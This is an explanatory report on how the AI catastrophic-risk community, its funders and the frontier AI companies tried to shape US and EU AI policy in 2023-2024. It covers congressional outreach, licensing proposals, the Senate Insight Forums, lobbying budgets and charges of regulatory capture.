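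Green-Lowe and Jakub Kraus of the Center for AI Policy said in *Talking With People Who Speak to Congressional Staffers about AI risk* that they had met more than 50 congressional staff and were drafting a model bill. Wasil may have met some of the same people, because he introduced several of his contacts to the centre's founder. The centre had counted 406 meetings by 2025, and Green-Lowe was still startled by how many staff had never heard that AI could be catastrophic.

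A commenter on Wasil's account, who had tried AI policy work in Washington in 2018, objected that it never mentioned committees or their chairs. The commenter argued that a small minority of members hold most of the power in Congress, and that the least powerful are the easiest to meet. Those members' staff, the commenter said, spend much of their time making visitors feel heard, while lobbyists with personal ties to the committee chairs negotiate the text of bills. On this view, an outsider could have 70 friendly meetings without reaching the people who make the decisions.

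Wasil agreed that committees were extremely important for anyone trying to pass a particular bill. After a member introduces a bill, it goes to a committee, whose chair largely decides whether the committee will discuss it. The bill also needs a champion on the committee, because many bills fail when nobody pushes for them. Congress had no AI committee, but he thought an advocate could usually narrow the likely committees to between one and three in each chamber. If a bill goes to several committees, any one of them can stop it.

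The objection is a good argument against using cold emails to pass laws, but a weaker one against using them to find out what Congress wanted to know. It also applies less to the rest of the network. Horizon had fellows on two relevant committees, and both Matheny and Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist who had worked with him in the White House, testified at congressional hearings in 2023. Alstott also shared a licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staff that spring. The community didn't have enough people to follow up with all the other offices.

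Other institutions helped meet the demand. Akin's *Congressional Staff Briefed on AI at Stanford* (2023), a law firm's notice, records that 28 congressional staff spent three days at a Stanford workshop on the benefits and risks of AI that summer. They included staff from several committees and from Representative Ted Lieu's office.

### Did the network already have too much influence?

Wasil thought that outsiders overestimated how much was going on behind the scenes in Washington, and that nobody was really in charge. Bordelon's investigation, published on 13 October 2023, described a sprawling network that Open Philanthropy had built across Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Wasil was looking for people pushing for particular laws, while Bordelon traced Open Philanthropy's money, which by then had paid for far more researchers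 and fellows than advocates.

The critics Bordelon quoted were worried partly about where lawmakers' attention would go. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, thought that a focus on extinction would distract them from bias, misinformation and threats to copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called the catastrophic scenarios "speculative science fiction". He also said that Congress tends to give a technology issue one burst of attention and then move on. If he is right, that is a reason to prepare early, but it also means that his own priorities might lose out. A RAND spokesperson replied that analysts could and should discuss catastrophic risks alongside AI's other effects.

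Critics also complained of conflicts of interest. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said that fellows should not work on issues where their funder had policy interests. He described Horizon as the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress". Open Philanthropy did have close links to AI companies. One of its programme officers sat on Anthropic's board, its former chief executive was married to Anthropic's president, and Moskovitz had invested in the company. Several researchers with Open Philanthropy funding supported licensing, which Raji feared would protect the leading companies from competitors.

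Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, called it "misguided" to think that money motivated the organisation, its funders or its grantees. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic into philanthropy. Levine also argued that rules for the most advanced models would fall hardest on the richest companies and so help smaller ones, which many experts disputed. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, had publicly opposed licensing in June, saying it "looks like picking winners", which is further evidence against the idea that the network was simply working for Anthropic.

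Zwetsloot said that the Horizon fellowship did not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for their beliefs about AI risk or direct fellows to particular offices. Levine said that Open Philanthropy had played no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows, even while it was incubating the programme. In its August 2022 description of the fellowship, Open Philanthropy did say that the programme would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in catastrophic risks, but it also said that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview.

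The fellows' work and opinions seem to have varied. Zwetsloot mentioned projects on auditing AI tools for equity and on Russian biotechnology, and one fellow had helped run a federal programme of free COVID tests. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that some fellows later published essays against the more apocalyptic arguments about AI. It also reported nine placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones.

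The critics had a stronger case about disclosure. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of Congress's ethics office, wanted full disclosure of where fellows came from. Zwetsloot did not say how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy, and Levine would not say how much Open Philanthropy had spent on fellows since the first grant. The Washington Examiner later reported that Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. Horizon had other donors and a rule against accepting money meant to influence particular policies, but it spent only $2.66 million in its first year as an independent non-profit. It probably depended heavily on one couple while describing itself as independent.

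The fellows' effect on policy is harder to establish. A spokesperson for Heinrich said his fellow always worked under senior staff, and Young's office said its fellow had little to do with AI. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was helping with the licensing plan. Supporters and critics told Bordelon that the network had grown mainly because Washington had so few staff who understood technology. In an office with few such staff, even a junior specialist could greatly influence how a senator understood AI, without deciding how the senator voted.

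The network's access also did not guarantee lasting support. Politico's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* described a loose campaign against strict rules in 2024, led by IBM and Meta and joined by the chipmaker Nvidia and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Lieu had said in 2023 that advanced AI "freaked out" even him. By 2024 he co-chaired the House's AI task force, and he told Politico that fear of advanced models was not enough to legislate on and that he would need to know exactly what harm a law was meant to prevent.

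## Which policy proposals were ready to be enacted?

When OpenAI released ChatGPT, the catastrophic-risk community had hundreds of policy ideas but, as far as the public record shows, no draft law. In 2023 its members argued publicly for licensing advanced AI, and one of them showed congressional staff a detailed plan. The first complete bill from one of its new Washington groups came out in April 2024.

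The least developed proposals are research ideas. An idea becomes a recommendation when somebody urges a government to adopt it, usually in a list with a sentence or two about each item. A detailed design answers the practical questions that a rule depends on, and bill text puts those answers into legal language that a legislature can vote on. Congress has its own offices that draft bills, so a group with a good design is nearly ready, while a group with only a list of recommendations still has most of the decisions to make.

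### Hundreds of ideas

In October and November 2022, just before ChatGPT's release, the think tank Rethink Priorities surveyed the field to find out which policies it wanted. For *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, MichaelA and MaxRa (2023) sent questions to 229 people they thought knew about AI governance from a longtermist point of view. They got 107 replies, about the number of full-time equivalents in the field. Open Philanthropy commissioned the survey, which aimed to increase "strategic clarity", meaning enough understanding to tell which nearer aims are worth pursuing.

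Respondents gave their "theory of victory", or main plan for how humanity could get through the arrival of transformative AI with lasting good results, and estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe and when transformative AI would arrive. They also rated how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 intermediate goals. The survey defined an intermediate goal as more specific than "reduce existential AI accident risk" but less specific than a particular intervention, and gave developing better or cheaper malaria vaccines as an example from global health. So even a goal that every respondent liked would have needed somebody to turn it into a policy.

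Rethink Priorities announced the survey on 17 March 2023 but left the ratings out of the announcement. Readers had to request access to a folder and follow rules about sharing its contents. MichaelA approved every request, generally within a day. By July the folder had reached its limit on individual users, and MichaelA opened it to anyone with the link. The survey therefore reached people who already knew to look for it, but an official who wanted to know what the field agreed on would probably never have heard of it. It also aged quickly. One author later wrote that it came before ChatGPT and that readers might notice "some odd omissions".

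There is more public evidence of agreement about what companies should do. *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (2023) reports a survey sent to 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society about 50 practices that AI laboratories might adopt. On average, the 51 who replied agreed with every practice. About 98% agreed that laboratories should assess risks before releasing a model, test it for dangerous capabilities and let third parties audit it. This suggests that company staff and outside experts could agree on the basics. But the survey doesn't help an official choose among the 50 practices, and respondents who think companies should adopt a practice may not want a law requiring it.

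Abi Olvera, working with Rethink Priorities, collected 443 policy ideas between mid-2022 and early 2023, many of them from private Google Docs. The database focused on US policies that might be feasible within five to ten years. It had columns for rating each idea's impact, feasibility and specificity, but none for the harm an idea might do. Olvera warned that most of the ratings were quick guesses by people without relevant expertise.

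Only people working on the subject could apply for access to the policy ideas, and Olvera asked them not to publish details. The reasons for these restrictions included privacy, public relations and the worry that somebody might act on an idea most of the community disliked. A few of the ideas were also in a fully public database, which accepted only ideas that came from public reports and scored well on impact, confidence, feasibility and specificity. The public-report requirement automatically excluded many ideas, so the small number in the public database is only weak evidence that few ideas were good.

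Keeping policy ideas in private Google Docs made them harder to improve, because budget officials and hostile lobbyists couldn't read them and find the faults.

By July 2023 the community had enough collections of government AI policy ideas that someone was maintaining an index of them, *List of lists of government AI policy ideas*. Its compiler thought international agreements seemed particularly important and neglected.

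### From a list to a bill

Luke Muehlhauser was Open Philanthropy's senior programme officer for AI governance, so he was well placed to know what the field had ready. On 17 April 2023, after many people had asked him for ideas, he published *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (Muehlhauser, 2023), a list of policies that he guessed would reduce existential risk. To his knowledge, nobody had worked out any of them in enough detail for a government to implement immediately. Experts had begun drafting details for most of them.

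Several of the 12 ideas depended on each other. Muehlhauser wanted the government to track cutting-edge chips and require a licence for anyone assembling a large cluster of them, since developers could otherwise evade other rules by using undeclared computing power. He also wanted to license frontier model development, partly because it would be hard to impose security requirements on developers the government didn't know about. Other ideas included independent safety tests, reports of AI incidents, clearer liability, an antitrust exemption so that competing companies could cooperate on safety, and a non-networked power switch for shutting down a large computing cluster in an emergency.

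His caveats were unusually strong for a list of recommendations. He spoke only for himself, not for Open Philanthropy or for Anthropic, where he was a board member. He wrote that none of the ideas had received enough scrutiny, that any of them might do more harm than good, and that the post shouldn't convince anyone. The caveats were honest, but an official who asked the largest funder's governance specialist for a policy in April 2023 would have received 12 possibilities and a warning not to rely on them.

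On 19 April, two days after Muehlhauser's post, Jeff Alstott of RAND emailed a more detailed plan, a licensing proposal, to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Alstott wanted requirements that would "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI and said he had shared the document with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He stressed that it was not a RAND report and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. A RAND spokesperson said this was because the proposal was not yet final.

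Alstott, who later testified to a Senate subcommittee, seems to have come closest that spring to giving Congress something it could use, though outsiders couldn't examine the plan to judge how close. Sharing an unfinished draft with staff is normal, and it lets them suggest changes before anyone has taken a public position. But critics of licensing could not respond to the most detailed proposal for it.

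The most thorough public proposal was *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), published in July. It argued that governments needed a process for setting safety standards, registration and reporting rules that would show regulators what developers were doing, and a way to make developers comply. It considered licensing as one way to ensure compliance. It also suggested initial standards, under which developers would assess a model's risks, have outside experts examine it, use the results to decide whether and how to release it, and keep watching for new dangers afterwards.

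*Frontier AI Regulation* had 24 authors, six of whom listed OpenAI or Google DeepMind as an affiliation. In a discussion of the paper on LessWrong, an online forum popular with the community, one author said that its main value was in bringing together people from many organisations to support regulating frontier models. The author accepted that writing with so many people often weakens the recommendations, but thought it was worth it. That seems right if the aim was to show officials that regulation had respectable supporters. Having so many authors was less useful for settling details. For example, the Centre for the Governance of AI, where Anderljung worked, wrote in its summary of the paper that a suitable regime "may even include licensing requirements".

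In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework for an AI law that would require companies developing advanced models to obtain licences from an independent oversight body. Licensing now had support from members of Congress in both parties, which the community's own papers lacked. But the framework only described what a future bill should contain, so neither chamber could vote on it.

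The Machine Intelligence Research Institute made the most ambitious requests. *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (Bourgon 2023) is its written statement, dated 29 November, for one of the Senate's closed meetings on AI. The statement proposed an international coalition whose members would not build smarter-than-human AI until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe. An alliance would restrict frontier AI hardware to a limited number of large, monitored clusters, with no exceptions for governments or militaries.

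Malo Bourgon, the institute's chief executive, also suggested more modest steps. Congress could set up a registry of the location, owner and use of advanced chips, give the Commerce Department more money to enforce export controls, and fund research into checking whether a computing cluster was training AI. Congress could have funded the enforcement or the research through an ordinary spending bill. The coalition mattered far more to the institute's argument, but it would have required years of diplomacy that nobody had started.

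The Center for AI Policy, a small group, was drafting a model bill in 2023 and published it as the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act in April 2024, more than 16 months after ChatGPT's release. The bill had the provisions of a statute, including a permit system and a new federal agency to run it.

| Proposal, closest to law first | Date | Stage | Public at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|
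| Center for AI Policy's model bill | April 2024 | Bill text | Yes |
| Alstott's licensing plan | April 2023 | Apparently a detailed design | No |
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework | September 2023 | Recommendations, with two senators' support | Yes |
| Anderljung and colleagues | July 2023 | Recommendations, with parts of a design | Yes |
| Bourgon's statement | November 2023 | Recommendations | Yes |
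| Muehlhauser's 12 ideas | April 2023 | Recommendations | Yes |
| Olvera's database | Mid-2022 to early 2023 | Mostly research ideas and recommendations | On request |
| Rethink Priorities' survey | October–November 2022 | Research ideas | On request |

The order in the middle of this ranking is debatable. The two senators' framework was less detailed than Anderljung and colleagues' paper, but the senators could introduce a bill themselves. No public proposal in 2023 combined a detailed design with a member of Congress ready to sponsor it.

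### How would licensing have worked?

Licensing appeared in most of the main proposals of 2023, so it is a good test of how much detail the field had worked out. Licensing requires a developer to satisfy a regulator beforehand, whereas under liability a court decides who pays after something has gone wrong. Supporters thought prior approval mattered for AI because some possible harms were too large for anyone to compensate.

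RAND's Gregory Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, gave one of the clearest descriptions on 3 January 2024. Smith used Microsoft, which supplied computing power to OpenAI, as an example of how a system with a licence at each stage might work:

1. Microsoft would need a licence for its high-performance data centres. The regulator would approve them as places to train frontier models and could require secure facilities and hardware.
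2. OpenAI would apply for a licence to train a particular model in one of those data centres. It would have to control who had access to the model, guard against theft by its own staff and test for dangerous capabilities at regular intervals.
3. Once it had trained the model, OpenAI would apply for another licence to release it. It would have to show that the model behaved safely and that it had fixed any problems found in testing.
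4. After release, OpenAI would monitor how people used the model and report new dangers to the regulator.

A government could simplify this by issuing one licence before training and attaching conditions to the later stages. It could also require a licence only for release and refuse it to any developer that had trained the model unsafely. Smith argued that a regulator should also examine models before release, because a foreign government might steal a dangerous model during training.

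This sequence is easy to follow, but a regulator couldn't have started work with it. The law would first have to define which models needed a licence. Muehlhauser had suggested a threshold based on either capabilities or computing power, such as the computing power that $1 billion could buy. Anderljung and colleagues defined frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that "could" have dangerous capabilities, since regulators might need to act before anyone knew whether a particular model did. They acknowledged that this definition was too imprecise for a regulation and suggested starting with models trained using a very large amount of computing power. The scope would be refined later, because better data and algorithms can produce strong models with less computing power.

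A compute threshold is much easier to check than a definition based on danger, but somebody has to pick the number, and Smith did not propose one. If the number is too low, universities and small companies need licences for harmless models. If it is too high, or if training becomes more efficient, dangerous models fall outside the law.

The test for granting a licence was even less settled. Developers could search for dangerous capabilities, but Smith described the science of evaluating AI as in its infancy, with leading companies still discovering new abilities in their models after release. If the tests found nothing, a regulator might have had to approve a model without knowing whether the tests were any good, while a stricter regulator could have refused every application on the same evidence. The law's effect would have depended heavily on who had to prove what, and the public proposals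 were vague about this.

Proposals also differed on who should run the system. Blumenthal and Hawley wanted an independent body, and Bourgon wanted a new government office. Smith thought the Commerce Department was plausible, since it had experience with export controls and was taking on new AI duties. The Energy Department had national laboratories, powerful computers and experience handling nuclear secrets. Either department would have needed more staff who understood machine learning, and most such people worked for companies or universities.

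Smith's article also gave no deadline for the regulator's decisions and no penalty for training without a licence. These omissions are understandable in a short piece for general readers. More technical work offered the kind of criticism that Kingdon thought proposals needed, but most of it arrived after the first rush of official interest. For example, *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a chapter on regulating frontier AI, cites several works on licensing, including Smith's article, a 2024 Harvard paper on the pitfalls of approving models before release, and a law review article on feasibility that was still forthcoming.

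The two sides also disputed whether licensing would entrench the leading companies or mainly burden them. The answer depended on the threshold, the cost of applying and the treatment of developers that publish their models for anyone to download. Because proposals left out these details, supporters had few specific answers to their opponents' many fears.

### What did Congress do with its AI bills?

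Congress passed only one of the 181 AI bills that Stanford HAI counted in 2023. Nobody seems to have published a count of those that concerned catastrophic risk. A bipartisan bill to stop AI from making nuclear launch decisions was clearly one of them. The share was probably small, because senators who wanted broad rules for advanced AI tended to publish frameworks before introducing bills. The Manhattan Institute's *A Playbook for AI Policy* lists Senator Josh Hawley's guiding principles in June 2023 and a "Framework for Mitigating Extreme AI Risks" from Senator Mitt Romney and colleagues in April 2024.

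One of 181 bills became law, so finished bill text would not have given the community much chance of passing a law in 2023. For the same reason, it is hard to blame the lack of a federal licensing law on the community's slow drafting.

Finished bill text could still have been useful, and not only to the congressional staff who asked Wasil for it, because it reveals disagreements that a framework can hide. Two senators may both support "licensing" and discover only when they see a specific threshold that one wants to license three companies and the other 300. Having that argument in 2022 would have saved time, even if the bill had failed.

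### The argument over unpreparedness

In mid-2023, while governments were still asking for help, a LessWrong user called Ras1513 asked in *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?* why people who had expected dangerous AI for two decades had not prepared public materials, policy advocates and political contacts. Community members who replied disagreed about what they should have prepared, and some thought the community had done rather well.

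One contributor to the thread, apparently Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, had expected AI risk to go mainstream, but not so suddenly. With more warning, he would have wanted the community to have more "huge asks" ready. He had assumed that its requests would become more ambitious gradually, as more people came to share its concerns. His comment suggests that even people who expected the attention had planned for the wrong pace. A gradual increase in attention would have left time to develop a modest proposal into a stronger one.

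Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety had prepared for a possible sudden change. In 2022 he noticed that well-connected people were becoming anxious about AI, and he expected improving models to make Google worry about its search business. He cut back his technical research to run a competition for arguments about AI risk and to start an overview of catastrophic risks and a textbook. He also finished a paper on why natural selection might favour AIs over humans, then held it until GPT-4's release so that more people would notice it. But the projects he listed were meant to explain the danger to experts and the public, and an official who was already persuaded would have needed something else.

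Another contributor rejected the premise, arguing that communication had gone well since ChatGPT. Extinction from AI had become a fairly respectable concern, newspapers had covered it sympathetically, and the British government was spending millions on safety. The contributor said that twenty years of work by the community had made this possible, and that only people who wanted strict international treaties could call the result an utter failure.

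That is a fair defence of the community's success in changing opinion, but it doesn't contradict Shah's point. A movement can persuade people that a danger is real before it has decided what they should do about it, and Muehlhauser's list suggests this is roughly what happened.

Others objected that the question relied on hindsight. The community had been tiny until recently, and preparing for sudden public interest would have taken people away from other work. One volunteer organiser was more critical, saying that the community had many more thinkers than doers and that the thinkers had sometimes discouraged public outreach.

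The most serious objection was that nobody could have known in advance which policies to request, so any plan would have gone out of date every couple of years. The survey of late 2022 supports this, because its authors thought it looked dated only months later. But the objection applies more to some parts of a proposal than to others. A compute threshold or a test for dangerous capabilities might need rewriting as the technology changes, whereas an inspector's right to enter a data centre, the penalty for lying to a regulator and a company's right to appeal could stay much the same. A small team of lawyers could have drafted those parts before 2022 and left the compute threshold to be filled in later.

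## Why did governments turn to AI companies for technical advice?

In 2023 officials wanted advice on what advanced AI could do and which rules would work. The catastrophic-risk community had about 100 people in AI governance and few finished proposals, so it could provide only part of that advice. The companies that built the models readily supplied the rest. OpenAI had only three people on its global affairs team at the start of that year, but it got officials' attention because it had the model everyone was asking about and its chief executive went to the meetings himself.

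### What officials couldn't get elsewhere

Senators were frank about how little they knew. Ross and Small (2023) reported in *What to Know in Washington* that Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the Senate hearing of 16 May, accepted that Congress lacked the expertise to regulate AI. Josh Hawley, the panel's senior Republican, liked the idea of guardrails but didn't know what they would be. "Nobody knows, right?" he said. Sam Altman told the panel that a new agency should license the most powerful systems. When Senator John Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to run it, Altman said he loved his current job and offered to recommend other people.

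The German Marshall Fund's *Taking Stock of the First AI Insight Forum* noted that lawmakers and federal agencies had already taken many steps on AI. But few people in government understood the newest models, and hiring more was difficult. A policy brief from Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, attributes the difficulty to higher pay in the private sector and describes a drawback to each of the usual remedies. Borrowing staff from companies, for example, builds expertise but raises the concern that they will return to their old employers.

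Academics could teach policymakers the basics, such as how a language model works, but they usually had no way of knowing what an unreleased model could do. Stanford HAI's (2023) programme for the August 2023 workshop for congressional staff lists mostly Stanford academics, who covered topics from neural networks to deepfakes. Executives from Google, Meta and Anthropic also spoke.

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it the following March. Until then, anyone who wanted to know what the model could do had to ask OpenAI or someone it had given access. One such outsider, Paul Christiano's non-profit the Alignment Research Center, tested the model for dangerous capabilities. The companies also knew what training cost, how long safety tests took and which security measures would slow their engineers down. Officials need this information to write rules, but a company that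 expects to be bound by a rule has a reason to exaggerate the burden of complying.

Officials who relied on a company could also get too favourable a picture of its products. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) described a meeting on 31 March 2023 at which OpenAI staff showed European Commission officials ChatGPT's safety features and explained that OpenAI could make the model refuse to share information on dangerous substances. Researchers had shown that users could get around such refusals with carefully worded prompts.

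### The companies' year of meetings

On 4 May 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI at the White House. After his Senate testimony, OpenAI's Sam Altman spent about a month touring world capitals, where he met heads of government and called for global regulation. In London he told reporters that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the EU's AI Act, but he soon said the company had no plans to leave.

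The White House announced its voluntary commitments on 21 July. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to test new models before release, with help from outsiders, and to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They also promised to develop ways of labelling AI-generated content. The promises about particular models covered only systems more powerful than those already on the market. The companies faced no penalty for breaking their promises. No earlier draft seems to be public, so it is hard to tell how much the companies changed the wording.

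Five days later Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and sharing knowledge with governments. It gave officials one place to ask about frontier models, and it was run by the companies they might need to regulate.

In September eight more companies made voluntary commitments. Three of them, IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, also had executives at the first Senate AI Insight Forum the next day (Miller 2023, *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*). Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, and Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young hosted nine of these closed meetings between September and December.

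Critics objected to the guest list before the first forum met. The Daily Beast's *Congress Is Blowing It When It Comes to AI Regulation* counted 13 technology chief executives among the 22 people expected to attend. Senator Elizabeth Warren called closed sessions for technology giants a "terrible precedent". The later forums were more varied. The table sorts participants by employer, using the official list in the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's policy roadmap of May 2024. Investors and consultancies count as companies, and five people appear twice because they attended two forums.

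| Affiliation | First forum | Other eight | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies and investors | 16 | 51 | 67 |
| Trade associations | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Advocacy groups, think tanks and other non-profits | 8 | 47 | 55 |
| Academia | 1 | 19 | 20 |
| Trade unions | 3 | 13 | 16 |
| Government, former officials and individuals | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Total | 31 | 143 | 174 |

Companies and investors had just over half the places at the first forum and 36% at the others. Most of these companies did not build frontier models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had eight places between them. The Future of Life Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had one each, and CSET, the Georgetown think tank, had two. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, academics who had both signed the pause letter, also attended. By headcount, people worried about catastrophe were almost as well represented as the frontier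 companies.

But Bengio, Russell and Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had a smaller audience when they spoke at the eighth forum, on "doomsday scenarios", in December. Only two senators besides the hosts attended any of it, while more than 65 had attended the first forum, where Altman, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk spoke. Schumer opened the December forum by giving each of the 17 participants 30 seconds or less to state their probability of doom.

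Mike Capps, co-founder of the AI company Howso, defended the closed format, telling Lazzaro (2023), in *2023’s most pleasant surprise*, that it kept people from seeking television moments. He found the senators well informed and saw about 80 congressional staff taking notes.

The roadmap that followed called for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on non-defence AI innovation, a figure from a commission that former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt had chaired. Everyone at the innovation forum, including academics and a union official, had supported spending at that level. The roadmap did not endorse licensing, which Altman and several members of the community had requested. The senators could agree to research money more easily because it pleased the companies and gave nobody in the room much reason to object.

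### How large were the policy teams?

OpenAI told the Financial Times that its global affairs team had grown from three people at the start of 2023 to 35, and that it planned to have 50 by the end of 2024, according to Computing's *OpenAI expands lobbying team to shape AI regulation*. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Bolsters Lobbying Arm Amid Regulatory Pressure* repeats the figures and dates the Financial Times report to 13 June 2024. A global affairs team does more than lobby, and the figures probably leave out some of the governance researchers whom McAleese counted at OpenAI.

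Comparable figures for the other frontier companies are scarce, so it is unclear whether OpenAI's more than tenfold growth was typical. *AI Lobby Expands*, a 2024 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that Anthropic had gone from three outside lobbyists to five, and OpenAI from three to 15. Nobody seems to have published a headcount for Google DeepMind's policy staff, and Google's lobbying disclosures cover the whole company.

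OpenAI spent little on federal lobbying in 2023. *AI Lobby Expands* put the total at $260,000, while the Center for AI Policy, which itself lobbied for strict rules, put it at $380,000. By either figure, OpenAI averaged no more than $95,000 a quarter, about what the Center for AI Policy and the Center for AI Safety each spent in the last quarter of that year. OpenAI then spent $800,000 in the first half of 2024. Microsoft, its largest investor, spent far more, with nearly $20 million going to lobbying of all kinds over roughly two years from the start of 2023.

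More than 450 organisations lobbied the federal government on AI in 2023, up from 158 the year before, according to OpenSecrets, which tracks money in American politics. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, cite a finding that the number of lobbyists working on AI rose by 120% in 2023 and that industry had hired 85% of them. Lobbying continued to grow, and TechCentral.ie later reported that Public Citizen, a consumer group, had counted more than 3,500 federal lobbyists working on AI in a single year, a quarter of the total. Bloomberg Government put lobbying firms' revenue from AI work since the start of 2023 at nearly $300 million. In September 2026, Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* reported that OpenAI had made three new appointments in state policy, including Jessica Schumer, a former Obama administration official and Chuck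 Schumer's daughter.

OpenAI, like the community, did most of its policy hiring after the attention of 2023 began. With three policy staff beforehand, it was no better staffed than a small think tank, but it could afford to grow much faster and had an investor that already knew Washington well.

### Did the advice change the law?

Comparing what a company asked for with what lawmakers then wrote is a better test of influence than looking at its meetings and budgets, which are weak evidence. Perrigo obtained a seven-page paper on the EU's AI Act that OpenAI had sent to European officials in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release. The main question was which systems would count as "high-risk", a label that brought strict duties on transparency, traceability and human oversight. The table compares three of OpenAI's requests with the version that the European Parliament approved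 on 14 June 2023.

| OpenAI's request, September 2022 | Parliament's text, June 2023 |
|---|---|
| Don't treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk by default | Dropped wording that suggested they were inherently high-risk, and gave "foundation models" a shorter list of duties |
| Drop an amendment that would make a system high-risk if people could mistake its output for human work | Left the amendment out |
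| Exempt some uses in employment and education, such as drafting job descriptions | Exempted systems that merely assist human decisions |

Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group that had followed the law closely, reviewed the paper and concluded that OpenAI "got what they asked for". She seems to be right on these three points, and the comparison is good evidence that the text moved in the industry's direction. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI was the reason. Google and Microsoft had also lobbied to move the burden from the developers of general-purpose systems to the companies that put them to risky uses, and ChatGPT's release then changed the debate before Parliament voted.

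OpenAI's September paper also shows how a request for expertise can become an opportunity to lobby. Three OpenAI staff had first met Commission officials in June 2022. A Commission source told Perrigo that the staff had worried about overregulation without describing what good regulation would look like. The paper, which OpenAI said it wrote because policymakers asked it to, provided that description.

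Some of OpenAI's advice was reasonable. Software that drafts a job description for a manager to edit is less dangerous than software that decides whom to hire, and a law that treated them alike would waste regulators' time. Parliament's text still required developers of foundation models, including OpenAI, to assess risks, prevent illegal content and disclose whether they had trained on copyrighted material. OpenAI told Perrigo that it supported the new category. EU negotiators changed the text again before their deal in December.

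### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics called the companies' access a step towards regulatory capture. Wei and colleagues define capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers. This definition excludes bad laws that no company wanted and good laws that a company helped to write.

The term "regulatory capture" covers two different fears. In the classic version, which goes back to the economist George Stigler, established companies welcome strict rules because smaller competitors can't afford to follow them. This was the main complaint about licensing. In the other version, companies get rules that are too weak, or no rules at all. Wei and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in January and February 2024, none of whom then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. In most of the 17 interviews, the experts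 were more worried about weak rules, although much of the public argument had been about licensing.

Most of the interviewees did not think that companies had captured US policy on general-purpose AI, though many disliked how much influence industry had. They mentioned agenda-setting most often as a channel of influence (15 interviews), ahead of direct advocacy (13) and influence on academics (10). They also suggested 14 different goals for regulation, which made it hard to say what the public interest was. Congress had passed hardly any AI laws by then, so there was little policy to capture.

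Regulatory capture can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes policymakers who know they lack expertise and turn to large technology companies for it, although those companies have their own interests. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also warns that capture need not involve corruption, and it cites this risk as an argument against a central AI regulator. It adds that large technology firms have often exploited existing rules instead of seeking new barriers to competition. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues put much of the blame on governments, which they describe as complicit.

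The companies replied that they had asked for rules that would bind them. Altman asked Congress for an agency that could take away OpenAI's licence. Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of government affairs, said the company wasn't trying to "quash regulations", because its goal was to make sure advanced AI benefited everyone, not to maximise profit. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) said that no single company should shape AI's future.

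Daniel Leufer of the campaign group Access Now told Perrigo that OpenAI boasted to politicians about its safety measures but resisted any proposal to make them the legal minimum.

OpenAI may have been sincere in both places. The licences Altman proposed would have applied to the most powerful systems, many of which nobody had built yet, while the high-risk label in Brussels would have covered products that OpenAI already sold. A company could easily fear future models enough to want strict rules for them, and still want light rules for the current models it needs for revenue. The voluntary commitments followed the same pattern. Officials could reasonably have used OpenAI's warnings about future models while discounting its claims about the burden on current products.

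The industry was also divided. According to people who attended the eighth Insight Forum, participants quickly rejected the theory that companies were raising alarms to shut out competitors. Russell noticed that several participants put the probability of doom at zero, and that they were almost exactly the people with a financial interest in AI. This is the impression of one participant who disagreed with them, but it suggests that much of the industry gained more from calming senators than from frightening them.

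### Where the companies and the community overlapped

The companies and the community shared staff, funders and directors, although this comparison has so far treated them as two groups. Anthropic is the clearest example. Moskovitz was among its investors and Muehlhauser was on its board. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, had led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. The table above counts Jack Clark and Jared Kaplan, the two Anthropic founders at the Insight Forums, as company representatives, but sorting participants by how much they feared catastrophe might well put them in the same group as Bourgon.

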